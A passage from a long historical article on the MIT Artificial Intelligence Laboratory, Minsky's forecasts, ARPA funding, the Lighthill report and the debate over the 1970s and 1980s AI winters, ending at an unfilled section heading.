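# The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's early optimism and the AI winters

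## The MIT laboratory and its forecasts, 1958 to 1970

The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was one of the first research groups to try to make computers do things that require intelligence in people. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two young mathematicians, started it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. By the mid-1960s it was one of the three main centres of artificial intelligence (AI) research in the United States, along with Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. It also produced famously bad forecasts, including Minsky's 1967 prediction, wrong by decades, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

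Histories of the field usually count two later "AI winters", one in the 1970s and one in the late 1980s, when AI fell short of high expectations, and research funding and public interest dropped sharply. AI researchers introduced the term at a panel discussion in 1984. The laboratory's optimism is often blamed in part for both winters. Whether it deserves that blame depends on what people there actually forecast, and on whether the agency that funded them, or anyone else, believed the forecasts.

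### A room, two programmers and a keypunch

Sources disagree on when the group began. Jerome Wiesner (1971), the MIT provost who announced the laboratory's formal establishment, dated its work from 1958. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history that drew on interviews with early members, gives 1959. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives September 1957 in one place and 1958 in another. The group's informal start helps explain the disagreement. Joel Moses, an early graduate student, told Chiou and colleagues that Minsky and McCarthy ran into the director of MIT's electronics research laboratory in a corridor, asked him for $50,000 and got it. McCarthy remembered a smaller deal, in which they got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine in return for supervising some mathematics students.

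McCarthy left for Stanford in the early 1960s. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had studied child development with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva, became Minsky's co-director.

Much larger funding came in 1963 from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the research agency of the US Defense Department. J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had once taught Minsky, ran ARPA's computing office and suggested a large computing laboratory to Robert Fano, an MIT engineer. Fano wrote the proposal for what became Project MAC, and ARPA accepted it. The project worked mainly on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, but about a third of its $2.3 million a year went to the AI group, according to the National Research Council, "with few specific objectives". That share, roughly $770,000, was about fifteen times what Moses remembered the founders asking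 for in the corridor. Minsky told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that the figure was a million dollars a year and that the government "was very loose then".

The historians Roland and Shiman, quoted by the Good Science Project, describe ARPA officials of the period telephoning researchers to ask whether they would like to do a project. ARPA issued no public call for bids, and the laboratory's directors decided how to spend the money. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, considers this "free rein to researchers" ARPA's essential contribution to the field. Minsky, in his 1983 *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence Memos*, likewise called the period a golden age in which the group spent an entire decade on whatever it thought best, "without compromise".

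Licklider's own writing makes it unlikely that the group won this money by promising thinking machines. In a 1960 paper about people and computers working as partners, he cited an Air Force study group's guess that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years for the partnership, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", which suggests he did not fund the group to meet a fixed date. Inside ARPA, he defended AI research as a route to better military command-and-control systems.

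After years of friction over floor space, money and working habits, the AI group left Project MAC in 1970 and became a separate laboratory. It lasted until 2003, when it merged with the Laboratory for Computer Science, the other descendant of Project MAC (MIT CSAIL, *LCS and AI Labs Merge*).

### Why a short timeline looked reasonable

Minsky and his colleagues worked almost entirely in what people now call symbolic AI, in which a programmer writes down explicit symbols and rules and the computer manipulates them. The main alternative, then as now, was to train a neural network on data. The idea behind symbolic AI appears in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave artificial intelligence its name. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. They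 also thought that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the main difficulty was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

Much of the later optimism follows from that sentence. If computers lack intelligence mostly because no one has written the programs, then a few clever people who are free to work as they like might write them fairly soon.

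Around 1960 James Slagle, one of Minsky's students, wrote SAINT, a program that solved calculus problems at the level of a college course. It used rules of thumb to turn a hard integral into easier ones until it reached forms listed in its table. Minsky recalled that after Slagle showed how to do it, the group wondered why students took so long to learn. Richard Greenblatt, an undergraduate who failed out of MIT because he spent all his time at the laboratory, wrote Mac Hack, a chess program that could beat some decent amateurs by the end of the decade. Adolfo Guzman's 1968 program SEE took a line drawing of a heap of flat-sided solids, some partly hiding others, and identified which surfaces belonged to which object.

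Calculus and chess are hard for people, which made the results look more significant than they were. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported in a 1983 book that the early researchers expected the principles behind great chess to underlie all intelligent behaviour. On that assumption, a machine that played decent chess was already much of the way to general intelligence. Nobody yet knew that writing a program to follow a nursery story would be harder, because nobody had tried very hard to do it.

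### The forecasts of 1961 and 1967

Two of Minsky's forecasts are certainly his, because he published them himself. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced both to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know what it could learn from old predictions. In 1961, aged 33, Minsky wrote that he was very optimistic about the eventual outcome of the work, and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016, so the forecast covered 55 years if measured by his own lifetime. He also hedged it with the word "may".

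Minsky's 1967 forecast was bolder. He listed what machines could already do (play games and learn to play them, handle abstract mathematics, and deal with expressions in ordinary language) and said he was convinced that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond them. The problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline falls between 1992 and 1997. No machine of the 1990s came close to fulfilling the forecast under any reading of "few" and "substantially".

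Some of his contemporaries made more extreme forecasts. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer at Carnegie, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". I.J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970, though, he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

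Some of these forecasts sound more extreme out of context. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to say people would keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. It is therefore unclear whether he was forecasting human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. Minsky's 1967 sentence has no such qualifications around it. In his defense, he was writing as one of a small group of optimists who agreed with one another. The vast majority of early AI papers gave no forecast of when a given level of AI would arrive.

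### What Minsky and Papert promised ARPA

The laboratory's proposal for 1970–71 survives in full and contains hardly any grand claims, though one would expect them in a grant proposal. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) set three immediate goals: robots that handle objects under visual control, programs that understand ordinary text and stories, and tools for applied mathematicians. They gave no date for human-level AI and did not offer to build it.

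They were also frank about the state of the art. They wrote that AI techniques were already quite advanced by human standards at puzzles and games, but that where a task called for some understanding of space, time, economics or what people want, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". Their vision programs worked only on artificially clean scenes with few shadows, while the goal was to handle a desk littered with books, pens and telephones. Guzman's SEE often failed on a scene as simple as a wall of identical blocks. Programs for proving theorems did well with a few facts but came to "an exponential stop" as more were added. When they printed a long and impressive conversation with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's block-stacking program, they warned ARPA twice not to read too much into it.

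Their example of what was missing comes from a children's story in which Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A program that accepts her statement as true will store a falsehood about the ball. Storing instead that Janet *thinks* the ball is bad would, they wrote, be a step in the right direction but still "dead wrong", because Janet wants the ball and is running it down to get a better trade. To follow the story, a program needs knowledge about bargaining, and it must account for the possibility that Bill sees through the ploy. No general principle of reasoning supplies this knowledge, so somebody has to put it into the program.

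Minsky and Papert were convinced that a powerful intelligence could get by in the real world on "the equivalent of less than a million statements". The list of things to know seemed endless at first, they wrote, but it was only large. They offered no evidence for the figure, and nothing else in the document is as close to the confidence of 1967. At an assumed rate of fifty statements per working day, one person would write about 10,000 a year, and a team of twenty would finish a million in five years. Minsky and Papert did not make that calculation, and they said that no one could sensibly launch such a project before there were convincing prototypes. Still, a reader at ARPA could have concluded that giving a machine common sense would take about as much work as writing an encyclopedia.

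ARPA seems to have accepted open-ended plans like this without complaint for most of the 1960s. As that changed, so did the laboratory's proposals. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (Minsky and Papert, 1973) opens its main text with a list of "Anticipated Milestones".

### "From three to eight years"

The most often quoted forecast is much worse than either of the ones Minsky published. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine of 20 November 1970 about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within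 months of that it would reach genius level, and soon afterwards its powers would be incalculable.

That would put human-level AI between 1973 and 1978. It would also mean that Minsky had cut his estimate by about two decades in three years. Yet the next month he told ARPA that his programs could not match a small child.

Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser collected a lot of evidence on his side. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, reported that Minsky was angry enough to write a long rebuttal. Daniel Crevier, another historian of the field, also described a vehement denial and a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach's article opens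 with the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into each room for a platform. According to Raphael, the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him. Crevier added that the real Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor, although *Life* described it as nearly ready to explore the moon by itself. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

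All this shows that Darrach was an unreliable reporter, but not quite that he invented this quotation. The rebuttal would be the best evidence, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy and asked his readers whether anyone had one. Raphael could speak about what happened in California, but not about a conversation with Minsky. In 1997 Minsky said that in 1970 he had believed an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", a line he credited to McCarthy. However, the earliest trace Muehlhauser could find of Minsky using it dates from 1981, and of McCarthy saying anything similar from 1977. People do revise their memories of forecasts that went wrong, and Minsky wrote in 1983 that his own memory was "as treacherous as anyone's".

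Darrach also got some things right about the laboratory's plans. He wrote that Minsky and Papert had just begun a two-year attack on the learning problem by trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and he quoted Papert as saying that it takes a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. This is recognisably the children's-story project in the ARPA proposal.

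Darrach wrote that he had checked Minsky's timetable with other researchers in the field and that many thought it somewhat wishful. "Give us 15 years" was a common reply. If that is accurate, 1985 was an ordinary guess among AI researchers, and the three-to-eight-year figure was only a hastier version of a view they shared. But Darrach is also the source for these replies, so they can't confirm that his reporting was reliable.

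The quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence of what Minsky believed, but the case that he was overoptimistic can rest on the 1967 forecast, which is in his own words. The quotation is still evidence of what the public heard, since readers of *Life* saw it attributed to Minsky, whether or not he said it. The National Research Council describes a general pattern in which researchers at MIT and Carnegie put forward bold visions that grew into excessive claims by the time they reached the public.

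### The people who were not convinced

Many well-informed people did not share the optimism. One was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had helped launch the field as a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal and had given Minsky and McCarthy a summer's work at Bell Laboratories in 1953. At a panel discussion in 1961, he granted that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but only if somebody first described the brain exactly, which nobody could do. He noted that computers had unusual difficulty with pattern recognition, judgment and insight, and suspected that these would need a different kind of machine, in which components work in groups and none has a simple job of its own. That sounds closer to a neural network than to anything at MIT, but in 1963 Shannon expected few spectacular results from neural models for a decade or two, and "remarkable advances" from programs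 built on rules of thumb. He also thought then that machines would not outsmart people and take over for a long time, if ever.

Shannon was responding to a lecture by John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories. Pierce began by saying that he was no expert on computers, then described what the AI programs of the day could not do. McCarthy told him that his picture was almost completely false because it was static, and that he was judging the future by present machines and by practices already going out of date. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted" and replied point by point.

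Minsky then tried to persuade Pierce. He said that the problems people could solve on the IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s, had become ten times harder in about two years. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the same machine with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. This repeats the Dartmouth assumption that the main obstacle was programming rather than hardware. (By one count that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704.) Minsky also offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a human. Pierce, a self-declared outsider, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Two of the world's leading AI researchers had failed to persuade him.

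The most thorough critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in each he found quick success on simple cases followed by unexpected trouble. He concluded that success on simple tasks was not evidence of progress toward hard ones. People seem to ignore irrelevant possibilities without checking them, and they use context to resolve ambiguity. A program of the 1960s had to check its possibilities one at a time, which is feasible only for small puzzles.

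Papert replied for MIT in a 1968 laboratory memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", which treated Dreyfus's report as a string of errors by a man who did not understand the technical work. Dreyfus's wording had left him open to this, because he often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant, as other passages make clear, a computer programmed by the methods of symbolic AI. The literal claim is far too strong, but Muehlhauser judged that the intended one was mostly right, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus at all, and often misdescribed what he had written when they did. Yet in the 1970 proposal, Minsky and Papert told ARPA that their techniques worked on toy problems and broke down when a task touched the rest of the world. Dreyfus agreed with them on that narrow point, but they differed over whether another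 million statements would fix the problem.

The first poll of the field seems to have been a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that (figures are rounded). The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. Minsky's forecast of a generation, counted from 1967, ends in the first few years of that range, which puts him on the optimistic side of the field but close to many of his colleagues. Respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were.

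## The 1970s: stalled programs, funding rules and the dispute over a first AI winter

In the usual account of the 1970s, AI programs failed to progress beyond small problems, sponsors tired of broken promises, and AI went through its first winter from about 1974 to 1980. In "There Was No 'First AI Winter'" (*Communications of the ACM*, December 2023), the historian of computing Thomas Haigh does not dispute that the programs stalled, but he argues that this winter never happened.

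### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

The laboratory's most admired program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 doctoral thesis. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how a generation of MIT students under Minsky built programs for microworlds, settings deliberately simplified so that there was very little to know. SHRDLU's microworld was a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids, with an arm to move them. The user typed English sentences on a teletype and the program typed replies, while a screen showed the scene in outline.

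In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd described a program that combined a full grammatical analysis of each sentence with a "heuristic understander", which used the rest of the conversation and facts about the world to decide what the sentence meant. His main idea was that the meaning of a word could be a piece of program to run. Suppose the user orders the robot arm to put the small pyramid on the green block. The program picks out the verb and the two noun phrases. It turns each noun phrase into a search through the list of objects, so "the small pyramid" becomes a search for an object that is both small and a pyramid. If the search finds two candidates, the program checks which one was mentioned last, and if that fails it asks the user. The verb then runs its own subroutine, which clears the top of the green block if necessary and makes the move.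 The program also kept a record of its actions so it could answer questions about them.

SHRDLU's small world made this much easier. The order "put the pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on the block and should go into the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU could check which reading fitted because it had a complete list of the objects and their locations, but no one could supply such a list for a newspaper story.

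In a 1991 interview with the historian Arthur Norberg, *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, Winograd said that he had worked through SHRDLU's famous printed conversation line by line. The program had some chance of answering a question from outside the dialogue if it was close in form and content to one inside it. He had never tried to make a program that someone else could use to move blocks around, because the pressure was for something he could demonstrate. Dave McDonald, his first research student, recalls in *SHRDLU resurrection* that Winograd patched the low-level code directly in the rush before his thesis defence and never carried the changes back to his source code. The students kept a saved copy of the running program and used it whenever they could, but changes to the laboratory's operating system gradually broke it.

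Minsky and Papert had earlier warned ARPA not to read too much into SHRDLU's conversation, but by June 1973 they were calling the program a "clear break-through" and making promises that built on it. They said they were "firmly committed" to a robot that could take a casual, spoken-style order to find and replace a faulty diode on a circuit board it had never seen. Another milestone was a camera and arm that would make a cup of instant coffee. They declined to date each milestone but said they would be surprised if any took as much as three years. They also guessed that intelligence has fewer subsystems than an Apollo mission, and that the laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of them.

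No robot could do the circuit-board job by 1976. Minsky's 1967 forecast was wrong by much more, but this one bears more directly on the laboratory's funding because he and Papert made it to their sponsor, about a task that anyone could check.

### The combinatorial explosion

Most AI programs of the period worked by search, trying sequences of actions until one reached the goal. The number of possible sequences grows rapidly with each added step, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, a plan of three steps has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences, and each further step multiplies the total by ten. A computer that checks 100,000 sequences a second would take the following times to check them all.

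| Steps in the plan | Possible sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | 10 seconds |
| 9 | 1 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 116 days |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 317 years |

A program's success with three-step plans is therefore almost no guide to how it will perform with twelve-step plans. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer ten times as fast gets through only one more step in the same time, and a million-fold gain in speed would add only six.

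Rules of thumb help much more. If a rule can discard eight of the ten choices at every step, only 4,096 sequences remain for a twelve-step plan, and the same computer can check them in a twenty-fifth of a second. But good rules depend on knowledge of the subject, so each new subject needed new ones. Slagle's rules for integrals, for example, are no use for stacking blocks. In the 1970s theorists also showed that many of the problems AI researchers cared about were "NP-complete" or worse, meaning that nobody knows a method that avoids explosive growth in the hardest cases. The Dartmouth proposal had blamed the lack of good programs, but it now seemed that for many problems there might be no fast general program to find.

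People at the laboratory seem to have realized this gradually. Danny Hillis, later a designer of parallel computers, visited as a freshman in 1974 and found AI in "explosive growth". When he came back as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that." This recollection, which Muehlhauser found in McCorduck's history, is one man's and was recorded long afterwards, but it fits what Winograd said about SHRDLU.

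### *Perceptrons* and the rival approach

Minsky and Papert are also accused of killing off research on neural networks, the main alternative to symbolic AI. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* dealt with a very simple kind of neural network. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. It is trained by adjusting the weights.

A perceptron cannot answer some simple questions correctly, whatever its weights are. One example is whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, when each input is either 0 or 1. Suppose the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*. The answer must be no when both inputs are 0, so *t* is at least 0. The answer must be yes when only one input is 1, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Since *t* is at least 0, *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both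 inputs are 1.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that classify pictures by combining the outputs of many small detectors. Such a perceptron can determine whether the number of black dots is odd or even only if at least one detector covers the whole picture, which defeats the purpose of using small ones. No fixed detector size is enough to determine, for pictures of every size, whether a figure is all in one piece. These theorems do not rule out networks with several trained layers, which can easily solve the two-input problem. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be fruitless but did not prove it.

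Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook Muehlhauser quotes, write that as a result of the book, funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing". Muehlhauser's summary doesn't include the budgets from before and after 1969 that would be needed to confirm this. There were also other reasons for the decline. Shannon had expected little from neural models as early as 1963. Haigh reports that when Elaine Rich dismissed them in her 1983 textbook, she cited the failure of all attempts to train a random network, not any theorem. On the other hand, MIT had a great deal of influence over what students learned. Patrick Winston, Minsky's successor as head of the laboratory, wrote the most popular textbook of the 1970s and left neural networks out entirely. The book probably hastened a decline that poor results had already begun. The charge against Minsky and Papert here is that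 they were too pessimistic about a rival method, not that they promised too much for their own.

### What ARPA wanted for its money

The rules on military research changed for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many in Congress thought the military had too much power over university science. The Mansfield Amendment restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. The National Research Council dates the amendment to 19 November 1969 and cites Public Law 91-121. Haigh dates the decisive restriction to 1973, when he says Congress explicitly barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, but he does not name the statute. The 1969 date is better documented, but funding for the AI laboratories seems to have changed in 1973.

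In October of that year McCarthy drafted a letter of protest, apparently meant for Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director. He and other project leaders, including Minsky and Papert, had just attended a meeting about a new ARPA policy and left with different understandings of it. Most understood that ARPA would stop giving laboratories general support and would instead pay for a few tasks with goals that researchers could reach by a set time. They also understood that ARPA would divide these tasks into subtasks and have a larger staff monitor the work. McCarthy expected universities to turn to the National Science Foundation for basic research money and to get much less of it.

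He also mentioned that ARPA had just funded a Stanford proposal of the old, open-ended kind, so ARPA was still making such grants nearly four years after the 1969 law. Missed milestones at MIT cannot have been the reason for the policy either, because Minsky and Papert had proposed the milestones only that June and had given themselves up to three years to meet them.

One of ARPA's models for the new policy was its speech-understanding project, which had a budget of $3 million a year for five years from 1971. The goal was a system that could handle a 1,000-word vocabulary, spoken by a few people in a quiet room on a restricted subject. According to the National Research Council, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but researchers and ARPA managers quarrelled over how the tests were run, and ARPA ended the project without the planned follow-on.

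George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director in 1975, pushed harder for applications. Licklider, who was again running the computing office, described the pressure in a long message to the heads of the AI laboratories that Easter. ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research in over ten years, and when asked what they had got for it, most defence officials answered "I don't know" or "nothing". Heilmeier wanted computers that could read Morse code through noise, pick key words out of speech and help with sonar. He did not want to keep funding open-ended research.

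Licklider also reported that the total budget for "intelligent systems", the heading that covered AI, would stay level for the coming year. That budget now also had to pay for applied work, so basic research would get less. The National Research Council likewise found that ARPA's AI money for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon "did not cease or even diminish much" while demands for interim reports and tangible results grew. Skinner judges Heilmeier less harshly than many of the researchers did, and credits him with mediating effectively between them and the Pentagon.

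Neither Haigh nor the National Research Council gives year-by-year figures for the MIT laboratory, so it is hard to say how it fared compared with the others. The officials complained about the lack of intelligent weapons, and would probably have made the same complaint to a laboratory that had never forecast human-level AI.

### The Lighthill report

The charge of broken promises fits Britain better. The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

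Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or work out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. Category B, for "bridge" and "building robots", lay between them and included most of the work on general-purpose intelligence. He judged it to be failing, and singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause. Programs succeeded only when their authors built in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject.

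SHRDLU was the obvious counterexample, and Lighthill discussed it in a separate postscript. He called Winograd's thesis a pleasure to read and thought it a real contribution to the psychology of language. But SHRDLU had needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a table top, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from being extended to a much wider world.

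Lighthill also criticized the field for its forecasts. Scientists he considered able and respected had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He granted that one might prefer to judge a field by its achievements rather than its early hopes, but he thought it fair to check the old predictions because people were still making wild ones. His criticism is the most direct evidence from the decade that overoptimism did AI some harm, but it doesn't establish how much of the blame belongs to MIT. Lighthill thanked about fifty people for their help, including Minsky, McCarthy and I.J. Good, but did not say who had made which prediction. He himself correctly predicted that nobody in the 20th century would build a general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge.

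It is less clear that the forecasts decided the outcome. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong. Haigh goes further and writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Given that belief, Lighthill might well have condemned category B even without the forecasts.

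AI researchers objected strongly. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the B in category B should stand for basic research, and that categories A and C could hardly flourish without it. McCarthy wrote in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* that Lighthill named many authors but no papers. That is nearly true, though Lighthill did mention a few works by title, including Winograd's thesis.

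According to an overview in the online edition of the report, the British academic establishment and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the next attempt at a major programme came in 1982. Russell and Norvig write that the British government ended support for AI in all but two universities. The report's effect in the United States is disputed. The National Research Council reports that the Defense Department set up its own panel in response, and that ARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. Saul Amarel, another leader in the field, maintained that the report "didn't affect this country".

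### Whether there was a first winter

Haigh believes that online summaries, more than historical scholarship, have spread the idea of a winter from 1974 to 1980. He tested the idea against membership figures for SIGART, the artificial intelligence group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, during the supposed winter. Membership grew about 23% a year between 1973 and 1978, somewhat faster than in the four years before the Lighthill report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART's rise did not simply reflect the growth of computing. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books throughout the 1970s.

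These figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse. The phrase count is the weaker measure, because a book attacking AI adds to it as much as a book praising it. But neither measure shows what happened to the budgets of a few elite laboratories. Anyone with an interest in AI could join SIGART, and most of its members did not depend on ARPA contracts. Even if MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had together dismissed 200 people, and all of them had given up their memberships, the 1978 total would have been 3,300 instead of 3,500, which would still have looked like a boom.

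Haigh more or less concedes this. Any slowdown at ARPA, he writes, would have hit the most visible laboratories hardest, and their members were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. This could explain how funding trouble at a few laboratories came to be described as a winter for the whole field. But MIT's was one of those laboratories, so the National Research Council's finding and Licklider's message are better evidence of what happened there than SIGART's membership. They suggest that funding stayed roughly level but came with many more conditions.

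The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, dates an AI boom to about 1975 to 1985. He accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report made basic research harder, but says the promise of applications kept overall government and industry funding up. Nilsson worked at the Stanford Research Institute, which had lost robotics money, so he had more reason than most to remember the period as a winter. If a winter requires both money and public interest to fall sharply, Britain's loss of support comes much closer to one than anything documented for the United States in the 1970s.

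## The 1980s: the laboratory's warnings, its companies and the market collapse

The downturn of the late 1980s is much less disputed. Haigh, who denies that the 1970s had an AI winter, wrote in his later Communications of the ACM column that the real one began in the late 1980s and lasted two decades. It followed a boom that had little to do with Minsky's old forecasts. Companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems, which apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task, and on special computers to run them.

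### What the boom promised

An expert system has a store of facts and if-then rules, and a program called an inference engine that applies them to each case. In the 1960s Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built DENDRAL, which historians generally count as the first expert system. It worked out the structure of a chemical compound from its formula and laboratory measurements. Feigenbaum concluded that success depended on the amount and quality of the expert knowledge in the program. Specialists could supply that knowledge if the subject was narrow enough, so an expert system was in effect a microworld with commercial value.

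XCON was the best advertisement for the idea. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon first delivered it to the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1980. DEC's VAX computers came in many configurations, and someone had to turn each customer's requirements into a specification the factory could build. XCON did this with 480 rules at first, and according to Haigh customers got their computers months sooner as a result. DEC put its yearly savings from XCON and a companion program at over $40 million, while Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, credit XCON alone with $40 million. Both figures are DEC's own estimates, and XCON's savings were far from typical. Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, write that DuPont used 100 expert systems and saved an estimated $10 million a year, or $100,000 per system.

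In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum led a campaign to present it as a threat to American industry, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly because of Japan and partly because the Reagan administration was expanding defence spending. Over ten years it spent an extra $1 billion on computer research, including AI, chips and parallel computers. The planned applications were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. DARPA wanted expert systems that had 30,000 rules and could apply 12,000 a second, when existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

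These goals were narrow by the standards of 1967, although the language around them was sometimes grander. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA envisioned machines that could "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". Muehlhauser considers the evidence mixed but concludes that the excitement was mainly about useful, specialised programs. In the collection of forecasts he used, he found only three forecasts of human-level AI made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three were extrapolations from the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

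The main exception was Cyc, a project to give a program common sense, which Doug Lenat began with money from an industrial consortium. Lenat estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Minsky and Papert's 1970 guess of less than a million statements works out at about 100 person-years. Even Lenat's estimate seems low compared with the work on the medical system MYCIN, whose builders needed twenty person-years to produce 475 rules, or about 24 per person per year. At that rate a million rules would take about 42,000 person-years. The comparison is rough, because a medical rule takes more work than a simple fact, but it suggests that the 1970 guess was far too low. Cyc now has 30 million rules, and Haigh writes that Lenat's grand vision for it did not materialise.

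### Two warnings in *Fortune*

In 1982 Patrick Winston, the head of the MIT laboratory, told *Fortune* magazine, "We're being whipsawed by our history." He said that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had become locked into ever-increasing exaggeration. He worried that a new fad would raise romantic expectations and end in great disappointment, "as happened before".

Winston's warning was also a confession, because he said "we", though he did not single out MIT. He can hardly have meant the 1960s, when the laboratory got its money easily. His description fits much better with the 1973 proposal, in which Minsky and Papert promised ARPA a robot that could repair circuit boards.

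Two years later *Fortune* reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, thought expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques and that cheaper computing had merely made them practical. They also said that significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. The magazine was paraphrasing both men, so the wording may not be Minsky's. His view had hardly changed since the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, which also described programming as a greater obstacle than the machines, but in 1984 he was using the argument to lower expectations.

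### The panel in Austin

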